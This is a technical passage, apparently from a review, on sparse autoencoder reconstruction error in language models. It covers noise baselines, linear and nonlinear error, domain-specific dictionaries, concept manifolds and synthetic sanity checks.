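The equal-cosine control is needed because two errors of the same size can turn an activation by different angles. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation. Its component along the activation is typically only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, of the vector's length. Random noise half as long as the activation therefore turns it by about 27°. An error of the same length turns it by 30° if the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit. Gurnee tested two versions of noise that matched the reconstruction's angle, one with the original activation's length and one with the reconstruction's. Both did about as much damage as noise at equal distance, so the extra rotation doesn't explain why reconstruction errors do more damage than random noise.

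The last row of the table tests the effect of shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make reconstructions too short. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length did almost no damage. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original's length made the result slightly worse, which is unsurprising because rescaling can increase the error. In the earlier example with $x = (3, 2, 1)$ and $\hat{x} = (3, 1.2, 1.6)$, rescaling $\hat{x}$ to the length of $x$ raises the squared error from 1 to 1.02.

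These controls rule out the overall loss of length as the cause. But shrinkage can also change an activation's direction, because weak latents lose a larger fraction of their strength than strong ones. Testing this would require correcting each latent separately.

Another possibility was that errors at different tokens reinforce one another, while random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32 of each passage. Every type of replacement did less damage than before, but the reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL of the noise at that token. The same was true at the next token, except in layer 11.

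The excess damage varied widely between tokens. For individual activations at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Some reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random point, while others were far worse. Token frequency didn't predict the excess, but tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

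### Attention outputs and a partial replication

The gap was much smaller when Gurnee replaced attention outputs. The reconstructions caused 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of random noise, so at one layer they did slightly less damage than noise. More of the gap came from the reconstructions being shorter than the original vectors. A smaller effect is plausible because replacing attention outputs leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

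In a reply to Gurnee, another researcher reported a partial replication on the MLP and attention outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, using noise at equal cosine similarity. The result differed from Gurnee's at the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, where random noise caused a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats, compared with 0.46 for the SAE. The researcher thought both results could be correct, because this SAE's reconstructions had a low cosine similarity to the originals and the damage from noise rose steeply in that range. SAEs might therefore do better than noise when errors are large and worse when they are small.

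### Why isotropic noise is a lenient comparison

Gurnee raised a possible flaw in the baseline: isotropic noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, but the network may depend mainly on some of them. For small errors, this can be made precise. The KL divergence is zero when the error is zero and can't be negative, so it initially grows with the square of the error. There are then 768 perpendicular directions $u_i$, with sensitivities $s_i \geq 0$, such that an error $\delta$ causes

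$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{768} s_i\,(u_i \cdot \delta)^2.$$

Isotropic noise of length $\epsilon$ puts an average of $\epsilon^2/768$ of its squared length along each direction. Its expected KL is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean sensitivity. If an SAE error of the same length has a share $q_i$ of its squared length along $u_i$, the ratio of the two is

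$$\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{noise}}} \approx \frac{\sum_i q_i s_i}{\bar{s}}.$$

Suppose that the network is equally sensitive to 150 directions and ignores the other 618. Isotropic noise puts 150/768, or 19.5%, of its squared length in the sensitive directions. An SAE error of the same size with 39% in those directions would do twice as much damage, and one with 88% would do 4.5 times as much, which covers almost the whole range that Gurnee found. It wouldn't be surprising for SAE errors to be this concentrated if activations mostly lie in the sensitive directions, since an SAE error is the difference between an activation and a vector built to resemble it.

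SAE errors and random noise may also differ in their first-order effect on the loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on Pythia models, points out that this effect is $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $\delta$ is the error. It averages to zero for isotropic noise, because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, but may not for an SAE's errors, which are systematic.

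Activations are far from isotropic. The same research log measures this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, it was 112 at layer 4 and 1.2 at layer 12. The layer 12 value mostly reflects a dominant direction of the kind that massive activations produce.

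Sensitivity, like variance, differs between directions, though high variance in a direction doesn't by itself imply high sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report that the KL response was up to about 70 times larger for the most responsive direction they tried than for the least responsive.

Unlike in the simplified example, real networks do not ignore most directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares two changes at an early layer. One completely randomized the activation within about four directions closely tied to the prediction, and the other halved its components along thousands of remaining directions. Both gave a KL of about 0.047, so the remaining directions together mattered as much as the four, though each mattered little on its own.

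### Noise that follows the spread of real activations

In an interim report on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that they varied as much in each direction as real activations do. Moving a real activation towards one of these random activations changed the model's output much more than moving it in an isotropic random direction.

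However, they defined each direction as the random activation minus the original one, so moving along it removes some of the original activation as well as adding something new. This turns the activation further than a perpendicular step of the same length would. For example, a perpendicular step as long as the activation turns it by 45°, but a step of that length towards a perpendicular activation of equal length turns it by about 67°. Heimersheim later added a note to the report expressing less confidence in some of its results for this reason.

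Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by taking the difference between two random activations, neither of which is the original:

$$d = z_1 - z_2, \qquad z_1, z_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of real activations. The means cancel, so $d$ has mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma$. Scaling $d$ to the length of the SAE's error gives noise that is larger in directions where activations vary more. Lee and Heimersheim call this the cov-random mixture. They also tested a "real mixture", the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a combination of feature directions.

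Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test on GPT-2 small with about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that the reconstruction did much more damage than isotropic noise, but the damage was not abnormal compared with the two new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL as the cov-random mixture. The real mixture's average KL was also generally similar.

Most of the excess damage Gurnee found seems to have come from the choice of noise. GPT-2 responds strongly to many errors in directions where activations vary, and an SAE's errors are mostly of this kind. Engels and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that the effect disappears under the better baseline, because Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers. Daniel Lee's longer write-up of the same experiments (2024) leaves open whether the baseline, the SAE or the layers cause this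 variation.

Lee and Heimersheim's result makes the errors less mysterious, but the spliced network's predictions are just as bad whichever noise we compare them with. The result counts against the idea that SAEs make unusually bad errors, and against using the ratio to isotropic noise to score the decoder.

Isotropic noise also exaggerates some evidence in favour of SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey changed the strengths of individual latents in a four-layer transformer and found that this affected the output more than random perturbations of the same size. Lindsey warned that isotropic noise was arguably a weak baseline and also tried more structured ones. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the directions of inactive latents, which affected the output more than isotropic noise did for every SAE they tested. Whether it also had more effect than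 the cov-random mixture depended on the type of SAE and its L0, and the latents of sparser SAEs had more effect.

### When good directions could make errors worse

Matching the covariance controls for which directions have a lot of variance, but not for whether an error is concentrated on a few features. According to one theory of superposition, later layers read features by taking dot products and ignore small changes, since these are usually interference. If they ignore changes below 0.2, they ignore almost all isotropic noise of length 1, which changes the dot product with each unit feature direction by only about 0.036. An error of length 1 along one feature direction changes that feature's value by 1, which is well above the threshold.

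If this is right, a decoder's errors could do more damage than noise because its directions are correct and its strengths are slightly off. Missing entire features would also do more damage than noise, since the error would be concentrated on those features. We therefore can't use the extra damage to distinguish a good dictionary with an inaccurate encoder from an incomplete dictionary.

Gurnee objected that this theory predicts consistently severe errors, whereas many reconstructions at layer 6 were no worse than the average random point. One could test the theory by slightly changing the strengths of the active latents and comparing the damage with that from adding equally large noise to the reconstruction. If the latents match features, changing their strengths should do more damage than the noise does.

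Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide indirect evidence about concentrated errors. They perturbed early-layer activations along pairs of perpendicular directions and along mixtures of each pair, and found how far they had to go before later activations changed by a set amount. They modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as depending on

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p,$$

where $f_i$ are directions of length one and $w_i$ are their sensitivities. With $p = 2$ and equal sensitivities, dividing a perturbation between two directions makes no difference. With a larger $p$, a mixture has less effect than a pure direction, so it must be longer to produce the same response.

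The average $p$ was 2.28 for the most active latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in Gemma-2-9B, 2.03 for isotropic directions, and 2.05 for directions based on differences between randomly paired activations. The latents' directions are therefore somewhat privileged in the network, and the covariance of the activations alone doesn't explain why.

But the preference is small. At $p = 2.28$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 4% longer than a pure direction to have the same effect, since $2^{1/2 - 1/p} \approx 1.04$. An even mixture of 100 directions would need to be about 33% longer if the same formula held, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test this. Latents that only roughly match features would lower the measured $p$, so the true preference could be stronger. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4.

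### What a fair noise baseline needs

The direct comparisons by Gurnee and by Lee and Heimersheim used GPT-2 small and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, so they provide little evidence about TopK or JumpReLU decoders in larger models. Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on measuring the network's sensitivity than on repeating the splicing test. Its results suggest that matching the noise to the activations' covariance is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

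Massive activations are a problem for this kind of noise. A normal distribution fitted to all of GPT-2's middle-layer activations would put most of the noise along the one direction that dominates their variance, where Delisle and Tan's SAEs made almost no error. A better method would fit the covariance without the extreme tokens, or remove the dominant direction and match the noise to the remaining directions. Real mixtures avoid part of the problem because most pairs of real activations contain no extreme token.

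Even noise with the same covariance as real activations can lack structure that the network responds to. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations with random ones of the same mean and covariance in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They passed each activation through a block of layers and measured how much its length changed. Real activations usually grew moderately, whereas random ones often shrank. At the best layer, the change in length alone separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997 depending on the model. This evidence is indirect, because a noise baseline adds a random difference to a real activation, whereas this experiment used entirely random activations, but it is a good reason to include real mixtures alongside synthetic noise.

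Adding and removing latents doesn't fully reproduce the structure of real activations either. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small random perturbations barely change the output. In their early-layer tests, this held until the perturbation had rotated the activation by about 40°. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry resemble those of real ones. An SAE's reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so it may lose some of the robustness of the activation it replaces.

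Plateaus also make a single ratio hard to interpret. If the noise is still on the plateau, its KL is close to zero, and a reconstruction with four times that KL may be nearly harmless. A fair test should report the absolute damage as well as the ratio, and vary the length of the perturbation. Lee and Heimersheim varied the length by extending each SAE's error at layer 6, where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. For standard SAEs, the KL curve stayed close to the curve for the cov-random mixture. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Daniel Lee suggests that end-to-end training may push errors outside the space that activations normally occupy, where they have little effect on the output until they become large.

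A decoder's error can also change direction without changing size. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different linearly readable information. On GPT-2 small, adding a training loss term for this information reduced the distortion of that information by about 11% with almost no change in reconstruction error. The spliced network's average KL was no worse, but the network did worse on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. A noise comparison should therefore include specific tasks as well.

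A stricter baseline would replace the current token's error with the decoder's error on an unrelated token, rescaled to the same length. This noise would have nearly the same distribution of directions as the true errors but no connection to the current text. If it did as much damage as the true error, the damage would come from the directions in which the decoder generally errs. If it did less, the decoder would be losing something specific to the token, such as a feature the network needed for that prediction.

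## What is in the part that the decoder leaves unexplained?

Comparisons with noise measure how much damage the error does, but the remedy depends on what the error contains. Researchers can train a larger dictionary if the error consists mainly of features that the dictionary was too small to include, but they need a different kind of decoder if it consists of structure that no sum of a few directions can express.

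Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features plus a dense part, which a few directions cannot describe. Number the features from most to least common, and suppose that an SAE has learned the first $m$. With feature directions $v_i$ and strengths $a_i$, the error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} a_i v_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i \le m} a_i v_i - \hat{x}\Big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

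The introduced error comes from how the SAE handles features it has learned. A latent can activate with the wrong strength, have a slightly wrong direction, or fail to activate. Nobody can measure these terms directly because the true features of a real network are unknown.

### Reasons to expect each kind of error

Missing features are almost inevitable, because a dictionary of any realistic size has to leave out the rarest ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through a simple case in which feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always at strength one. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the remaining error is

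$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

This error falls toward zero as a power law. There is also direct evidence of missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their SAE with 34 million latents.

Dense structure is a problem for any sparse code. If part of the activation is Gaussian noise spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions, a code that keeps the noise's 64 largest components captures only about 12% of its squared length. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model. With $K$ active latents and $k$ dimensions, the captured share is at most on the order of $K \log k / k$, so it approaches zero if $k$ grows while $K$ stays fixed.

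Larger dictionaries help very little with such noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell roughly as the dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations, so doubling the dictionary removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations. This supports their suggestion that unstructured noise could produce the apparent floor in their scaling law, though it doesn't establish that GPT-4's activations contain such noise.

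The unexplained part may include information that is relevant to almost every prediction, because a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the network and are not just an accident of training. Some of them track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph.

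### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and text from the Pile in passages of 1,024 tokens. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 and tested them on the rest.

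One regression predicts the whole error vector. It finds the matrix $B$ and constant vector $c$ that minimize the average of

$$\lVert (x - \hat{x}) - (Bx + c) \rVert^2.$$

The other predicts only the squared length of the error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Engels and colleagues score both by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for.

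The $R^2$ for predicting the error vector ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE, which the abstract summarizes as "about half". The prediction was worse for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that these scores are averages over coordinates, so they can differ from the share of the error's total variance that the regression predicts. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an $R^2$ of 80%, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 20%, the average is 50% but the regression predicts 74% of the total variance.

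Engels and colleagues write in their abstract that "> 90%" of the error's norm, or length, can be linearly predicted from the activation. Their regressions predict the squared norm, and the reported $R^2$ is between 70% and 95%, so 90% is near the top of the range. That range seems not to hold at every layer, because they also describe a low $R^2$ in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. A high $R^2$ here means that the tokens with a large error can be predicted from the activation, not that 90% of the error itself can be.

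Missing features would explain why the length is so predictable. Suppose that the missing features are perpendicular to one another and to the learned ones, and that feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when present. Take the vector $a = \sum_{i>m} s_i v_i$. Its dot product with the activation is

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{\text{missing features present}} s_i^2,$$

which is exactly the squared length of the missing part. In a real network the features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be less accurate. Simpler explanations do not seem to work as well. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the network's loss all predicted the error's size much less accurately than the full activation did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

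One SAE's errors also predict another's. At the same layer, multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a constant gave a good estimate of a larger SAE's squared error on that token. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, though the error is somewhat lower.

### Linear and nonlinear error as dictionaries grow

The regression splits the error into a linear part, $Bx + c$, and a nonlinear part, which is what the regression fails to predict. Least squares makes the two parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the error.

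At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU of SAEs with $W$ latents as

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 for every dictionary size. Subtracting it from the total gives the linear part.

| Latents | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% | 61% |
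| 131,072 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 51% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 44% |
| Limit of the fit | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 34% |

According to these fits, a larger dictionary reduces the linear error but does not change the nonlinear error. A 64-fold increase in size halves the linear error. The last row extrapolates far beyond the SAEs that anyone has trained, so it is much less certain than the others.

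The nonlinear part also stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At other layers it shrank somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. SAEs with more active latents had less nonlinear error.

### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues expected the nonlinear part to contain fewer missing features. To test this, they took the error of one SAE with about 16,000 latents, in which the two parts were roughly equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with about 0.54 for the one trained on the linear part. The latents of the linear part's SAE also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could use a description of a latent to predict where it activates.

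Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original SAE. An FVU of 0.54 is also high for something that supposedly consists largely of sparse features. Perhaps these features are so rare that the new SAE missed most of them too, or perhaps much of the linear part isn't sparse.

Another test was whether a linear function of the activation could predict the squared length of each part of the error, as it should if that part is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the linear part was notably more predictable than that of the nonlinear part. The squared length of the full activation was almost perfectly predictable.

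The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ much less in how they affect the network. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. In SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more. So a decoder that captured all the linear error would still damage the network's predictions, because it would leave out the nonlinear error.

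Unexplained variance is only one way to measure what a decoder misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that researchers use the term "dark matter" for at least three different quantities. In the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but 39% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes. A path through many layers can pick up an error at each one. Some researchers instead report the share of prompts they tried for which they found a satisfying explanation, which was about a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These three measures cannot be converted into one another.

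### Better encoding and earlier layers

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the SAE's encoder by replacing it with gradient pursuit, which searches for good latents and strengths separately for each activation. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents on each token the same. Total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed.

The small improvement is surprising if the nonlinear part consists mainly of errors that the encoder introduces. The dictionary may have adapted to its original encoder during training, so that replacing the encoder afterwards helped little. The Pythia-160M comparison by Choi and colleagues fits this explanation, since SAEs trained with matching pursuit from the start reconstructed activations much better than TopK SAEs. Gradient pursuit is also only an approximate search. The result therefore puts a limit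 on what this replacement can fix, but a different encoder might fix more.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the SAE's error at layer 20 from earlier parts of the network, using other SAEs' reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. Each reconstruction predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help in tracing circuits, because part of an otherwise unexplained error node can be attributed to upstream latents, though most of the error remains unexplained.

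The SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this number is misleading. If $r$ is the nonlinear error, then $\hat{x} = x - (Bx + c) - r$. The reconstruction contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed, so it is guaranteed to predict some of that error.

### Does linearly predictable mean not yet learned?

The linear error is not the same as the set of missing features that a larger dictionary would capture, because other kinds of error are also linearly predictable, and some missing features are not. The best argument for treating them as the same applies only when the missing features occupy a subspace perpendicular to everything else in the activation. In that case, a linear map can project onto the subspace and recover the features exactly.

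Dense structure is the clearest example. If it occupies its own subspace, the same projection recovers it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the linear part of the error contains both missing features and dense structure. According to their fits, about a third of the error would still be linear with an infinitely large dictionary, so a shortage of latents cannot explain that portion.

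Learned features can also leave linear error. If an SAE always outputs 90% of the activation $x$, its error is $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked for this. They found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation, so uniform shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

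Uneven shrinkage could still produce such a value. Suppose that an SAE has latents for two perpendicular features, and that an activation has strength 4 along the first and 1 along the second. If the SAE reproduces 95% of the first and 50% of the second, the error is $(0.2, 0.5)$, which is a linear function of the activation and has a cosine similarity of 0.59 to it. An SAE could also have a latent for a feature but fail to activate it when the feature is weak. This may partly explain why the error is less predictable in SAEs with more active latents, although those SAEs could also have learned different features.

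In the other direction, linear regression is particularly bad at predicting rare features. Let a missing feature have strength one on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and let other features add interference with variance $\sigma^2$ along its direction. If the rest of the activation gives no clue to the interference, the best linear prediction of the feature's strength has

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + \sigma^2}.$$

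With $p = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is only 9%. Yet the feature is ten times as strong as the typical interference, so a latent with a threshold of 0.5 would detect it almost perfectly. The regression would assign 91% of the feature's contribution to the nonlinear error, even though an ordinary SAE could learn the feature. A hidden behaviour that affects very few tokens could end up in the nonlinear error for the same reason.

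Engels and colleagues' own simulations give some support to this concern. In one, they simulated each activation by adding up about 100 features, drawn from a set of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and imitated an SAE by deleting some of the features. The error therefore consisted entirely of missing features. If the method worked, the remaining features plus the predicted error would have explained the same share of the variance however many features were missing. But the share dipped when an intermediate number were missing, so part of the missing features looked like nonlinear error.

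They had better results with more realistic data. They used a real SAE's reconstructions as the activations and masked some of its latents. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the new reconstruction, to imitate introduced error. The estimated amounts of dense and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But uneven shrinkage would have been a harder test than independent noise, which is the easiest kind of introduced error to separate because no regression can predict it.

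The strongest evidence for missing features is therefore the decline of the linear part in larger dictionaries, rather than its predictability. But this decline could also occur because a larger dictionary splits features the smaller one already had into finer versions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more direct experiment by Leask and colleagues, who moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same activations. Adding the latents that were unlike any in the smaller SAE reduced the squared error by about 10%. The smaller SAE had clearly missed something, but this result falls well short of showing that most of the error consists of missing features.

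### Training on a single domain

A feature that is rare in general text can be common in specialist text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested whether a general dictionary therefore uses its latents on the wrong features for specialist text. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size.

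The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general SAEs across the range of L0, and they recovered more of the network's loss. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. Examples from a general SAE on the same kind of text included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Less of the medical SAEs' error was linearly predictable, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked.

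This suggests that rare features make up a substantial part of a general SAE's error on specialist text, and that enlarging the dictionary is not the only way to capture them. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the medical SAEs were trained on the kind of text used to compare them, including its multiple-choice format, and the main description of the experiment mentions no held-out test set. The SAEs saw the data only about once, however, which limits memorization. Some of the gain probably comes from fitting common features more accurately in a narrower setting, rather than from finding rare ones. A difference in the average activation can't explain the gain, because the score ignored constant errors.

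Domain-specific training apparently did not reduce the nonlinear part of the error. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher nonlinear FVU than Gemma Scope's. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance, not of the error, so a higher value would mean that the nonlinear part itself grew.

This approach helps an auditor only if they have some idea of which subject to examine. A medical SAE is a good tool for studying how a model handles diagnoses, but an auditor who doesn't know the subject of a hidden objective can't choose a training domain for finding it.

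### Curved structure

Some concepts have values that form a continuum or a cycle, such as temperatures or days of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations for such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation from the centre of one value towards the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the network's output smoothly.

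A sparse decoder can represent a curve, but it may need many latents to do so. Take a circle of radius one in a plane. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. If only one latent can be active, the decoder has to place $n$ latents around the circle and use the nearest. With the best strength for each point, the average squared error is

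$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right).$$

The unexplained share is 18% with four latents, 5% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. Each latent responds to one stretch of the circle, so examining a single latent doesn't reveal that the circle exists.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the compact solution in five types of SAE at three levels of sparsity. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed it. The score kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The SAEs had spread each manifold over many overlapping latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. On the manifold for years, for example, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

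This finding concerns the latents, not the error. All the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, and they stress that a good reconstruction must preserve the geometry even if no single latent shows it. Curved structure therefore need not end up in the unexplained part, but it can when the decoder has too few latents to follow the curve closely, as in the synthetic surfaces that Zaher and colleagues studied.

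It is also unclear whether a curve is one feature or several. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each of the 10,000 words was a separate feature by construction, but the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. If language models form circles in this way, a decoder that uses a separate latent for each month would be representing twelve features correctly, not breaking up one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the question as open. It also notes that Bhalla and colleagues' plots come from template sentences at one layer, and that their theorem about recovering manifolds assumes a compact group of latents that they did not find in real SAEs.

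Curved structure could still increase the error indirectly, by taking latents away from rare features. Michaud and colleagues extend their model to a feature whose error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent for how fast features become rarer, the SAE can lower its loss more by adding latents to a common manifold than by using them for rare features. In a simulation with one such manifold and 100 million latents, the SAE found only 3 million features. The SAE would then explain the manifold well, and the error would consist of ordinary rare features that the SAE could easily have represented.

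A circle is unlikely to cause this, because its error falls quickly. With one active latent, the squared error on a surface with $D$ intrinsic dimensions falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$. The simulation used $\alpha = 0.5$, so in this simple setting a surface would need more than four dimensions to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues also found that their SAEs soon stopped adding useful latents when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as direction. They leave open whether the features of real networks vary in this way, and so whether real SAEs miss rare features because they use too many latents on common manifolds.

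## Does a high score show that the decoder found the network's own features?

A high score is evidence that the decoder found the network's own features only if a decoder that could not have found them would score lower. If a dictionary of random directions explained 80% of the variance and a trained one explained 85%, most of the trained dictionary's score would come from having many latents to choose from. Researchers call this comparison a null baseline. The comparison with PCA was a mild version, since PCA also learns from the activations. Stricter baselines use random directions in the dictionary or random weights in the network. Researchers can also build activations from known features and count how many the decoder finds.

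### Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features. Each feature was a random direction, and an average of 20 were present at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the SAEs matched the data in size and sparsity. For each feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

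When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation before larger groups add detail.) With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

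In a more realistic version, the chance that a feature was present ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

The SAEs found almost only the most common features, so these percentages somewhat overstate the failure. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. But this also makes explained variance look less informative, because the SAE that had learned the features behind nearly everything in the data scored about the same as the others, which had learned the features behind roughly half of it.

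The test may be harder than the real problem in one respect. A dot product with one feature's direction also picks up interference from about 20 others. If strengths are around one, this interference is typically about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, and about 40 inactive features look as strong as a typical active one. With 160 features active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the typical interference would be 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues, however, argue that real networks would be harder because their features are correlated.

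They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. The table gives the results with 20 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | Average best cosine similarity to a true feature |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 |

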